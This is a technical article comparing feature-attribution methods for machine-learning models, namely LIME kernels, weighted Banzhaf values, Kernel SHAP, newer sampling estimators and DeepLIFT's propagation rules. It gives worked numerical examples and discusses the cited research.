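Marichal and Mathonet obtained this formula in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), six years before LIME appeared. They were studying voting and coalitions, where $p_j$ is the probability that player $j$ joins, and they called the result the weighted Banzhaf index. When every $p_j$ is 1/2, it becomes the ordinary Banzhaf value, a case they credit to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman. They also proved that the index treats the players symmetrically exactly when all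 the $p_j$ are equal.

A kernel based on Euclidean distance meets the condition. When $m$ features are missing, the squared distance between the on/off vectors is $m$, and

$$\exp(-m/\sigma^2)=\bigl(e^{-1/\sigma^2}\bigr)^m,$$

so every missing feature multiplies the weight by the same factor. If LIME also samples all the on/off inputs equally often and keeps all the features, it has missingness, consistency and symmetry, and lacks only local accuracy. By van Batenburg's corrected theorem, no rule other than the Shapley value can give up less.

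Marichal and Mathonet also showed that if all the features share one probability $p$, averaging the weighted Banzhaf index over every $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. In the sickness example, each symptom's score is $5-8p$, and the average over $p$ is 1, which is its Shapley value. LIME uses a single value of $p$, and a kernel that favours nearby inputs makes it greater than 1/2. The Shapley value averages over all $p$, including values below 1/2, which favour inputs with most features missing.

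The regression's ridge penalty preserves consistency when the weights factorise, because it multiplies each score by a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the model. The other penalty, a limit on the number of features, makes LIME inconsistent. Suppose a model returns $3z'_1+2z'_2$ and the user wants only one feature. LIME keeps the first and gives it a score of 3. If someone changes the model to $3z'_1+4z'_2$, LIME keeps the second feature instead, and the first one's score drops to 0 although its marginal contributions haven't changed. The package keeps ten features by default for tables, so this can happen whenever a table has more than ten columns.

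### A feature that the model ignores

The weights may not factorise into one term per feature. For example, a model with three features might output 1 if features 2 and 3 are both present and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 never affects the output. Suppose the input with all three features has weight 4, each input with two features has weight 2, each input with one has weight 1, and the input with none has weight 0. These weights would factorise if the last one were 1/2, because each missing feature would then halve the weight.

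Write $a$ for the constant, $b$ for the score of feature 1 and $c$ for the score of each of the other two. The conditions for the best fit are

$$13a+9b+18c=6,\qquad 9a+9b+12c=4,\qquad 9a+6b+15c=6,$$

and their solution is $a=-3/5$, $b=1/15$ and $c=11/15$. The ignored feature gets a positive score. Local accuracy fails as well, since $g$ gives 14/15 for the full input and the model gives 1.

If we flip the model's sign, so that it returns −1 instead of 1, every score from the regression also changes sign, and feature 1's score falls from 1/15 to −1/15. Its marginal contributions are zero in both models, so none of them has fallen, and consistency requires that its score not fall either. Any nonzero score for a feature the model ignores leads to the same contradiction, because flipping the model's sign always flips the sign of the score.

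This happens because the weights make the features correlated. With the empty input left out of the regression, the other features are more likely to be present when feature 1 is absent. Samples containing feature 2 have 6/9 of the weight when feature 1 is present and 3/4 when it is absent. The correlation would do no harm if the model were additive, because $g$ could then fit the model exactly. Here, the model responds to a combination of features that $g$ has no term for. Feature 1 carries a little information about that combination, which the regression uses to reduce the error.

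Those weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the package's defaults for images distort the scores much less. For an image with three patches and the same kind of model, LIME with the default cosine kernel gives the ignored patch a score of 0.008 and the other two 0.77 each. LIME is mathematically inconsistent here, but a user would hardly notice.

The sampling scheme also matters, because inputs that LIME draws more often count for more in the regression, just as if they had larger weights. The paper's scheme picks the number of features first, so it draws the full and the empty input more often than any particular input in between. If 0, 1, 2 or 3 features are equally likely to remain and the weights halve for each missing feature, the ignored feature gets about −0.02 instead of zero. This can happen even though the kernel factorises, because the sampling doesn't.

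The settings for tables do best on this test, although they fit the on/off form worst. The package draws each column separately and uses Euclidean distance, so with enough samples and no limit on the number of features, the scores are weighted Banzhaf values of the averaged model. The scores are not very local, though, because a random value falls in the explained row's quartile about a quarter of the time, and with ten columns the kernel raises this only to an effective $p$ of about 0.27. Each score is therefore mostly an average over rows that match the explained row on roughly a quarter of the other features.

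For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested Euclidean distance. The weight then factorises over the missing patches, even when the distance is measured on pixels, because the squared distance is a sum over those patches. The LIME package switched to cosine distance, for which the weight doesn't factorise. A user can switch back, but would also need a much wider kernel, because with Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, each missing patch would divide the weight by almost 3,000.

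### Very wide and very narrow kernels

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analysed the cosine kernel at its extremes. They assumed LIME queries every on/off input, fits an intercept and applies no penalty. As the kernel gets very wide, all the weights approach 1 and, by the result of Hammer and Holzman, the scores approach ordinary Banzhaf values.

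As LIME's weighting kernel gets very narrow, the scores approach leave-one-out values. The leave-one-out value of a feature is the change in output when that feature alone is removed from the full input, which for fever in the sickness example is $2-5=-3$. The full input gets almost all the weight, but it can't determine the scores by itself. The inputs with one feature missing have the next largest weights, and together with the full input they provide $M+1$ outputs for the $M+1$ unknowns. Lin and colleagues computed the scoring rule numerically for a range of widths and found that its distance from leave-one-out shrinks towards zero, but they didn't prove this limit.

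Both limits are consistent because the Banzhaf value averages marginal contributions and leave-one-out uses a single one. Under these assumptions, the cosine kernel can therefore violate consistency only at intermediate widths.

Lin and colleagues also concluded that the package's default widths put LIME very close to the Banzhaf value for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features. But their calculation does not fully match the package. They set $\sigma^2$, not $\sigma$, to the package's width values, which makes the kernel for images flatter than it is in practice, and they used the cosine formula for tables as well. The conclusion still seems to hold for images. With 20 patches and the actual default kernel, the average weighted sample has about 54% of its patches present, compared with 50% for the Banzhaf value, because nearly all on/off images have about half their patches missing and the kernel can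 give extra weight to few others. For tables, the effective $p$ is closer to 0.27. For text, the calculation leaves out the sampling scheme, which produces messages with very few words left as often as messages with half of them.

Coming close to the Banzhaf value, where LIME does so, may be an advantage. Lin and colleagues studied how much the scores can move when the model's outputs change slightly. One measure is the length of the vector of score changes divided by the length of the vector of changes in all $2^M$ outputs. Among the rules that treat features symmetrically and keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contribution, the Banzhaf value has the lowest worst-case ratio and leave-one-out the highest. With 20 features, the worst-case ratios are about 0.002 for Banzhaf, 0.32 for Shapley and 4.6 for leave-one-out. If the change is measured instead by the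 largest shift in any single output, all three rules have the same bound. The Banzhaf value therefore has an advantage only on the first measure, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

### Formulas for large samples

In parallel work, Damien Garreau and co-authors study what LIME returns in the limit of many samples, including the effects of its sampling scheme. Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg started with tabular data in 2020. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) analyzed text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, and *What does LIME really see in images* covers images.

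The image paper reports a very simple limit, in which the score of a patch is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by a coefficient. It is easy to see where such a formula comes from if the model is linear in the pixels. Switching a patch off then changes the output by a fixed amount, whatever the state of the other patches:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{patch } i} c_u\,(x_u-r_u),$$

where $c_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $x_u$ the pixel's value and $r_u$ the value of its stand-in. With black as the stand-in, $r_u$ is zero and only coefficient times pixel value remains. The additive form now fits the model exactly, so any positive weights lead to the same scores, and these are also the Shapley values. Local accuracy and consistency hold without any special choice of kernel.

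*What does LIME really see in images* also compares LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the explained one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. In its experiments, LIME's scores for sufficiently smooth models resembled the integrated gradients summed over each patch. For a linear model the two agree exactly if they use the same stand-in, since the gradient is the same everywhere on the path. The resemblance is probably due more to the models than to the methods, since even methods built on very different ideas tend to agree where a model is nearly linear. The choice of kernel hardly matters there, though it does for models like the sickness example, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

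### A good fit instead of an exact sum

LIME's designers could reasonably answer the charge that it lacks local accuracy by saying that they never aimed for an exact sum. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for "local fidelity", which means that the explanation has to correspond to how the model behaves near the input. A line fitted to a cloud of points usually misses any particular point, and forcing it through one of them makes it fit the others less well.

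On the sickness example, LIME's explanation has a weighted squared error of 64/9, or 7.1. The Shapley explanation, with a base value of 0 and scores of 1, has an error of 16 with the same weights. Most of the difference comes from requiring the base value to equal the model's output with everything missing. Without that requirement, but with $g$ still having to equal 2 for the patient with both symptoms, the best fit has a base value of 4 and scores of −1, and its error is 8. It seems odd to require an exact match at the input furthest away when the explanation is supposed to be about the neighbourhood of one input.

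LIME's fit isn't good here either. A constant of 28/9 with no scores has an error of 65/9, and adding the scores removes only one sixty-fifth of it. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. The package returns $R^2$, the share of variation that the explanation accounts for, and the value of $g$ at the explained input. Here $R^2$ is about 0.015 and $g$ is 2.89 where the model gives 2, so a user who checked these values would have good reason to disregard the scores.

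The reply is less convincing when people use the scores for arithmetic. The usual advice for reading a LIME explanation of a text is to subtract the scores of deleted words from the model's output. In one newsgroup message, the model puts the probability of atheism at 0.57, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should leave about 0.31. This calculation starts from the model's output rather than LIME's approximation of it, which is harmless only when the two are close. In the sickness example, subtracting fever's score of −1/3 from the output of 2 predicts 2.33 without the fever, but the model gives 5. With a very narrow kernel, fever's score would be −3 and the prediction would be correct, but the prediction with both symptoms removed would be 8, and the model gives 0.

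## Kernel SHAP, or LIME with a different kernel

Lundberg and Lee asked which settings of LIME's regression would make it return Shapley values. Their answer, Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper, keeps the squared error, drops the penalty on complexity and replaces the kernel. If $|z'|$ is the number of features present in a sample, the new weights are

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

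This is the Shapley kernel, and Kernel SHAP is the regression that uses it. The weight depends only on how many features are present. With three features, every sample with one or two of them gets 1/3. With 15 features, a sample that lacks one feature gets 1/15, while a sample with seven features gets about 0.00004. (These and the other worked numbers below are own calculations unless a source is named.)

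### Two infinite weights

The formula divides by zero when no feature is present and when all of them are. Lundberg and Lee read both weights as infinite. A regression cannot afford any error on a sample with infinite weight, so $g$ has to match the model on these two inputs:

$$\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=f(x).$$

Together, these constraints are equivalent to local accuracy with a fixed base value, a property LIME lacks. In practice, one avoids computing with infinite weights by setting $\phi_0$ to the model's output with all features missing, writing one score as the required total minus the other scores, and fitting those other scores.

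In the sickness example, we can see the effect of the infinite weights by replacing them with a finite weight $W$ and letting $W$ grow. The inputs "fever only" and "cough only" keep their Shapley weight of 1/2, and the inputs with both symptoms and with neither get weight $W$. The best fit has a score of 1 for each symptom and a constant of $4/(2W+1)$. At $W=1/2$ all four weights are equal and the constant is 2, as it was for LIME. At $W=100$ the constant is 0.02. As $W$ goes to infinity the constant goes to 0, so in the limit $g$ gives exactly 2 for the patient with both symptoms.

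When the constraints are imposed from the start, the regression has two cases left to fit, "fever only" and "cough only". They have equal weights, so the scores are the Shapley values, (1, 1), as in the earlier constrained regression.

The other small example was a model that outputs 1 if features 2 and 3 are both present and 0 otherwise. One set of LIME weights gave feature 1, which the model ignores, a score of 1/15. Under the Shapley kernel, features 2 and 3 get the same score, $c$, and feature 1 gets $1-2c$. The six samples with one or two features have equal weights, and their squared errors add up to $12c^2-12c+4$. This sum is smallest at $c=1/2$, so feature 1 scores 0 and features 2 and 3 score 1/2 each.

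### Why the regression returns Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference of means, and a mean is the best least-squares estimate for a set of points, so it is natural to look for weights that make a regression reproduce the Shapley value. They leave the proof to a supplement, and one NIPS reviewer complained that it was incomplete. A short argument is possible. *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels* (Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino, 2024) contains most of it, and solves the regression for any kernel that depends only on the number of features present.

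Suppose the regression has found its best scores. Raise feature $i$'s score slightly and lower feature $j$'s by the same amount. The total stays the same, so the constraints still hold, and at the minimum such a trade cannot reduce the error. The trade only affects samples that contain one of the two features without the other. Each of these consists of a set $T$ with neither feature, plus either $i$ or $j$. When one compares the errors on $T\cup\{i\}$ and $T\cup\{j\}$, the scores of the features in $T$ cancel, and what is left is

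$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_{T}\pi_{|T|+1}\,\bigl[f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_{T}\pi_{|T|+1}} ,$$

where $\pi_s$ is the weight of a sample with $s$ features. The gap between two scores is thus a weighted average of how much more the model outputs with $i$ than with $j$ in the same company.

Subtracting one Shapley value from another gives a formula of the same kind, in which the set $T$ has the weight

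$$\frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!} .$$

The Shapley kernel, written out in factorials, is $(M-1)/M$ times this, and the constant factor cancels in the fraction above. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on every gap between two scores. The constraints also make them agree on the total, so they agree on every score. The argument also shows that if the weights depend only on the number of features, any weights not proportional to the Shapley kernel will give a wrong gap for some model.

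The trade between $i$ and $j$ did not rely on the constraints, so the formula for the gaps between scores also holds for LIME when its weights depend only on the number of features present, it keeps every feature, and it applies no penalty. Requiring the scores to add up to the exact total therefore shifts them all by the same amount. In the three-feature example, weights that halve for each missing feature give LIME scores of (0, 2/3, 2/3), which add up to 4/3. Imposing the exact total subtracts 1/9 from each, giving (−1/9, 5/9, 5/9). These scores satisfy local accuracy, but a feature that the model ignores now has a negative score. Getting the exact sum without this error requires changing the weights too.

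### An older result, and what it joins

Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that, while preparing their paper, they found an equivalent of their theorem in econometrics, where the Shapley value solves a constrained quadratic minimisation. They cite a 1988 chapter by Charnes and co-authors on "extremal principle solutions" of games. Hiraki and colleagues trace their own minimisation to the game theorists Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, who in 1998 reduced a closely related problem to the same minimisation. The mathematics therefore existed well before anyone used it to explain a classifier. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee connected it to LIME, which gave them a practical way to estimate Shapley values for any model one can query.

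This seems the firmest of the links in the 2017 paper. The link is that a local regression, given the right weights and constraints, produces the same numbers as an average over the orders in which features can join, even though the two procedures have different origins. Readers can check this without deciding whether people should want Shapley values.

The theorem also depends very little on the class of six methods. Its proof needs a sum over on/off features, a squared error and a set of weights. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit a regression to samples of this kind, and the theorem would be equally true if neither had been on the list. Lundberg and Lee do use the class to reach it. LIME is additive, and the Shapley values are the only additive scores with the three properties, so they ask whether LIME's regression can recover them. That is a good reason to look for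 a kernel, but the one they found doesn't make ordinary LIME an approximation to Shapley values, because LIME uses a different kernel.

### The fit is no longer local

LIME gives more weight to samples that resemble the explained input, whereas the Shapley kernel gives a set of features the same weight as its complement. In an image with 15 patches, a version missing 14 patches gets the same weight as a version missing one. Lundberg and Lee plot the weights for 15 features and remark that their symmetry sets them apart from earlier kernels. Of the 32,766 samples with finite weight, the 30 that contain one or 14 features have about a third of the total.

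In the sickness example, weights that halve with each missing symptom centred the regression on the patient with both symptoms and gave each symptom a score of −1/3. If the weights instead halve with each symptom present, the regression centres on someone with neither, and each symptom scores 7/3. The Shapley kernel gives each symptom a score of 1 in both cases. Swapping the explained input and the empty input only changes the sign of every Shapley value, because each score then measures the effect of removing a feature instead of adding it.

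Local accuracy does not make up for this, because it concerns only the explained input. Shapley values can still poorly predict the effect of removing a feature. If a model outputs 1 when 50 features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.02, which is a fair share of the difference in output between the empty and full inputs, but removing any one feature takes the output from 1 to 0.

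Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the purpose is to account for the whole difference between the prediction and the base value, there is some reason to weight nearly blank and nearly complete images alike. LIME was designed to describe how the model behaves near one input, and for that purpose a nearly complete image should count more than a nearly blank one. The three properties of Theorem 1 determine which weighting to use, although none of them is explicitly about weighting.

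### Exact sums with more local weights

Hiraki and colleagues wanted to keep the exact sum and restore the preference for nearby samples. Since they had solved the regression for every kernel based on the number of features, they could put in the weights they preferred and read off the scores. If one scales the weights so that the denominator in the formula for the gaps is 1, and writes $v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\varnothing)$, the solution is

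$$\phi_j = a_j+\frac{1}{M}\Bigl[v(F)-\sum_{i\in F}a_i\Bigr],\qquad a_j=\sum_{S\ni j,\ S\neq F}\pi_{|S|}\,v(S).$$

Each feature's attribution starts as a weighted sum of the outputs of the sets that contain it. Dividing any surplus or shortfall equally among the features then makes the attributions add up to the required total, but it can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect on the output.

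Three of their kernels give more weight to samples near the explained input. The linear kernel is proportional to the number of features present. The exponential kernel doubles with each additional feature, which makes it a LIME kernel with Euclidean distance and a particular width. The concave kernel also rises, but by less with each additional feature. They also included a flat kernel, which yields the least-squares prenucleolus, a known solution from game theory.

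The table applies these kernels to a model that outputs 1 only if every feature except the first is present. The three-feature case is the earlier example.

| Kernel | Weight of a sample with $s$ features, up to scale | Ignored feature, 3 features | Ignored feature, 4 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/\bigl[\binom{M}{s}s(M-s)\bigr]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | $1$ | 0 | 0.063 |
| Linear | $s$ | −0.111 | −0.031 |
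| Exponential | $2^s$ | −0.111 | −0.083 |
| Concave | $s(2M-s)$ | −0.077 | 0.005 |

The flat kernel agrees with Shapley's for three features, as Hiraki and colleagues state, but not for four. With two features all the kernels agree, because the only samples left to fit are the two with a single feature, which have equal weights. The sickness example has two features, so every kernel gives it the same attributions.

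The nonzero scores in these examples reflect a general result. All of the rules have local accuracy and symmetry, and missingness has no effect when every feature is present. By van Batenburg's corrected theorem, a rule with those properties that differs from the Shapley value must lack consistency. With three or more features, a regression weighted by the number of features can have at most two of these properties: an exact sum, weights that favour the neighbourhood, and consistency. LIME with a factorising kernel lacks the exact sum, Kernel SHAP lacks weights that favour the neighbourhood, and the 2024 kernels lack consistency.

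Hiraki and colleagues left open how much the choice matters on real data. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) provide some evidence in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They compared several of these kernels on a concrete-strength dataset with 15 features and a census-income dataset with 11. They scored features for the model as a whole, and the value of a set of features was the performance of a model retrained on that set alone. They then removed features in order of their scores, retraining each time, and added up the drops in performance, weighting each drop 0.8 times as much as the one before. Higher totals mean that the important features were removed first.

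| Data and model | Exact Shapley | Flat kernel | Linear kernel | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, boosted trees | 0.5320 | 0.5289 | 0.5280 | 0.4593 |
| Concrete, neural network | 0.4912 | 0.4934 | 0.4904 | 0.4957 |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.0700 | 0.0702 | 0.0702 | 0.0703 |
| Income, neural network | 0.0543 | 0.0531 | 0.0558 | 0.0561 |

The exponential kernel does clearly worse than the rest in the first row and slightly better in the other three, but most of the differences are small. The test measures only the order of the features, so it can't show whether the scores themselves are useful, and it doesn't cover single predictions. It gives users little reason to prefer one kernel and no evidence that consistency improves rankings.

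### Estimating the scores from samples

An exact regression needs the model's output for every on/off combination of the features, or more than a million outputs for 20 features. The alternative kernels don't reduce that number. On the concrete data with boosted trees, Liu and colleagues needed 11 to 14 minutes for each alternative kernel and for the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of the combinations instead of all of them.

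Older sampling methods estimate each feature's score separately, by sampling its marginal contributions. A regression uses each model output to estimate all the scores at once, so it should need fewer model evaluations. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its input features and one that used only three of 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated one feature's score 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. Kernel SHAP reached accurate values with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling values did, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from both.

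The test covered only two features of two trees, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. The version of Kernel SHAP tested also used a debiased lasso, which favours solutions with few nonzero scores, whereas Theorem 2 sets the penalty to zero. This penalty should help most with the tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features. Lundberg and Lee do say the gain in accuracy is largest with such regularisation.

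A more careful analysis came from Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, with the 2017 paper's second author among its authors. Suppose one draws samples $Z$ with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, leaving out the empty and the full input, whose outputs enter through the constraints. The solution then depends on the model's total $v(F)$ and on two averages,

$$A=\mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\,v(Z)\bigr].$$

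The matrix $A$ records how often each feature, and each pair of features, is present. It does not depend on the model, so one can compute it exactly, but Kernel SHAP estimates both $A$ and $b$ from the same samples. That makes it hard to prove that its estimates are unbiased (right on average), although they converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows.

Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased version that uses the exact $A$. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census-income dataset and split the error into bias and variance. Most of the error in both versions was variance. The original had almost no bias and much less variance, so they recommended it over their unbiased version. They found the same pattern in further examples and two other datasets. An additive model helps to explain why. The original recovers such a model's scores exactly from any sample rich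 enough to determine them, because its errors in $A$ and $b$ cancel, whereas the errors in $b$ remain when $A$ is exact.

They also proposed drawing samples in pairs, each with its complement, which suits a kernel that gives both the same weight. They proved that pairing lowers the variance of the unbiased version for the same number of model evaluations, provided that the model meets a certain condition, and they observed a similar gain for the original. They also addressed the lack of guidance on how many samples Kernel SHAP needs. Since the variance of the unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, a user can estimate the remaining uncertainty and stop when it is small enough.

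Later estimators draw different samples. Leverage SHAP, a modification of Kernel SHAP, picks samples according to their influence on the regression. Liu and colleagues instead use the weighted Banzhaf index, whose average over every probability $p$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. Their method estimates the index at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of $p$ and combines the results with Simpson's rule, a standard way to approximate an integral.

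On the concrete data with boosted trees, the new method scored 0.5319 on the removal test in 14.7 seconds. The exact Shapley values scored 0.5320 but took more than 11 minutes, and Leverage SHAP scored 0.5081. On a crime dataset with 121 features, where exact values are infeasible to compute, the new method scored 0.2014 with boosted trees, compared with 0.1913 for Leverage SHAP and 0.1483 for Kernel SHAP. With a neural network, the new method scored 0.2409, Leverage SHAP 0.1991 and Kernel SHAP 0.1589.

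These scores don't measure estimation error as directly as they seem to. On the income data with boosted trees, the new method scored 0.0732, higher than the 0.0700 scored by the exact Shapley values it estimates. No estimate can be more accurate than the exact values, so the test must be measuring something other than estimation error. Kernel SHAP's scores may also be low partly because it is designed to explain predictions, while the test gives higher scores for finding features that matter to a retrained model.

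### A rule that needs no sampling

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, reduced the computation in another way. For each feature, their rule averages only two marginal contributions, one from adding the feature first and one from adding it last. It then divides any remainder equally among the features for which at least one of the two is nonzero. With $M$ features this takes at most $2M+2$ model outputs, so 512 features need at most 1,026. The scores are deterministic given the model outputs.

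In the sickness example, each symptom contributes 5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes last, so the rule gives (1, 1). In the three-feature example, it gives (0, 1/2, 1/2). Both results match the Shapley values, and Hiraki and colleagues prove that the rule always matches them when the model's features interact at most in pairs. Unlike the 2024 kernels, the rule always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. However, it no longer favors nearby samples, because it weights the two ends equally and skips everything between them.

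They tested it on a neural network and on boosted trees that predict California house prices, adding random features to the original eight. With up to 16 features, they could compute exact Shapley values, and the rule's estimates were closer to these than Kernel SHAP's were. The random features may make the task easier, since they have no real connection to house prices and so give the rule less to get wrong.

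The rule can fail when a feature contributes only if it is added neither first nor last. Take a model that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is missing, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 adds nothing when it comes first or last, but it adds 1 when it joins feature 2 alone. The Shapley values are (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), but the rule gives zero to all three features. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may understate such interactions. They also note that the scores can jump when a small change in the model makes a zero contribution slightly nonzero, because the remainder then goes to a different group of features.

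## DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

Kernel SHAP works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs, but it may need thousands of them to explain one prediction. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) works only on neural networks and is much faster. It runs the network once on the input being explained and once on a reference input, then computes all the scores in a single backward pass through the layers. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised its rules.

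### Differences from a reference

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's output is called its activation.

Gradients can give misleading feature scores in such a network, although they take little compute. Suppose the output equals $x_1+x_2$ up to a ceiling of 1. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is zero for both features, and removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both seem unimportant. DeepLIFT compares the output with its value at (0, 0) and gives each feature half of the difference.

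The opposite problem arises with a ReLU whose bias is −10, which outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. Just above that point, gradient times input gives the input a score of about 10 and the bias a score of −10, though the output is barely above zero. DeepLIFT gives the input a score equal to the output and does not score the bias.

The user chooses the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image. For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the original sequence.

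Running the network on the reference input gives every neuron a reference activation. Write $\Delta t$ for the activation of a target neuron $t$ minus its reference activation, and $C_{x_i\to t}$ for the part of that difference that DeepLIFT attributes to $x_i$. The central requirement, which its designers call summation-to-delta, is

$$\sum_i C_{x_i\to t}=\Delta t .$$

To pass contributions backwards, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, $m_{x\to t}=C_{x\to t}/\Delta x$. It resembles a derivative, but measures the slope over the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers combine by a chain rule,

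$$m_{x\to z}=\sum_j m_{x\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to z},$$

where the $y_j$ are the neurons between $x$ and $z$. The computation starts at the output, works back to the input features, and finally multiplies each feature's multiplier by its difference from the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the chain rule preserves summation-to-delta.

DeepLIFT uses a different rule for each kind of component. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of an input is its weight. A ReLU has only one input, which must account for the whole change in its output, so the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the output divided by the change in the input. When the input is very close to its reference, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

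### A network that computes a maximum

The larger of two numbers can be written as $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which is a small neural network. Take the input (5, 4) and the reference (0, 0). (The worked numbers in this section are own calculations unless a source is named.)

The ReLU's input and output are both 1, and both are 0 on the reference, so its multiplier is 1. The first feature affects the output only through the ReLU, so it gets $5\times1=5$. The second feature has a direct path with a multiplier of 1 and a path through the ReLU with a multiplier of −1. These cancel, so the second feature gets 0.

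The Rescale scores are therefore (5, 0). The network returns 0 with both features missing, 5 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 5 with both. The first feature contributes 5 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second contributes 4 or 0, so its Shapley value is 2. Both pairs of scores add up to 5, but Rescale gives the second feature a score of 0 even though it would have produced 4 alone.

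The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a separate rule for networks with a built-in maximum unit, and that rule also assigns all of the attribution to the largest input.

The 2017 version added a second rule for non-linear functions, RevealCancel. It divides the change in a neuron's input $u$ into the sum of the positive terms, $\Delta u^+$, and the sum of the negative ones, $\Delta u^-$, and works out the effect of each. With $u^0$ for the reference value and $\sigma$ for the non-linear function, the positive part gets

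$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(u^0+\Delta u^+)-\sigma(u^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(u^0+\Delta u^-+\Delta u^+)-\sigma(u^0+\Delta u^-)\bigr],$$

and the negative part gets the same expression with the signs exchanged. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive and the negative terms.

In the example, $\Delta u^+$ is 5 and $\Delta u^-$ is −4. The positive part gets $\tfrac12(5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=3$, and the negative part gets $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-5)=-2$. The first feature therefore scores 3. The second scores 4 on its direct path and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of 2. These RevealCancel scores equal the features' Shapley values.

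RevealCancel matches the Shapley values here because only one feature contributes positively to the ReLU's input and only one contributes negatively. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3)$ has the input (2, 1, 1) and a reference of zeros, RevealCancel treats the first two features as one player and divides that player's credit between them in proportion to their size. Its scores are (1.67, 0.83, −0.50), while the Shapley values are (1.83, 0.83, −0.67). Rescale is less accurate, with scores of (2, 1, −1). *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes Rescale as an approximation that puts a neuron's inputs into one group and RevealCancel as one that uses two. More groups would give a closer approximation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

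### How SHAP changed DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule is the clearest case of the unification improving a method it covered. In their 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's existing rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and proposed choosing them by computing Shapley values for each component. They illustrated this with the maximum function, where the result differs from DeepLIFT's. The next version of the DeepLIFT paper cites theirs for the connection to Shapley values and presents RevealCancel as an improved approximation of them. A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper counted this influence among its strengths.

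The change also helped in practice, though not everywhere. Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, into which they inserted short patterns that attract the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both patterns. Rescale occasionally gave the TAL1 pattern no positive score in such sequences, and RevealCancel corrected this.

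But using RevealCancel throughout the network produced noisier scores than using it only in the last, fully connected layer, with Rescale in the earlier layers. Shrikumar and colleagues think that the early layers act as pattern detectors, and that when a detector does not fire, its input may be just noise. Rescale then passes nothing back, while RevealCancel may give the positive and negative parts of the noise opposite scores. This is similar to the NIPS reviewer's example of a filter looking at white noise. In both cases, the score nearer to the Shapley value was arguably the worse explanation. On handwritten digits, however, Rescale did worse than RevealCancel.

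### The sum that DeepLIFT does not fit

DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy by design, since local accuracy is summation-to-delta with the output on the reference, $f(r)$, as the base value. It also satisfies missingness. A feature's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, so a feature that has its reference value in the explained input gets an attribution of zero.

LIME chooses its scores so that the explanation model $g$ predicts the original model's output when some features are missing. DeepLIFT never runs the network on such inputs. To explain the maximum, it evaluates the network at (5, 4) and (0, 0), but not at (5, 0) or (0, 4). RevealCancel does measure the effect of leaving out some terms, but only within one neuron at a time.

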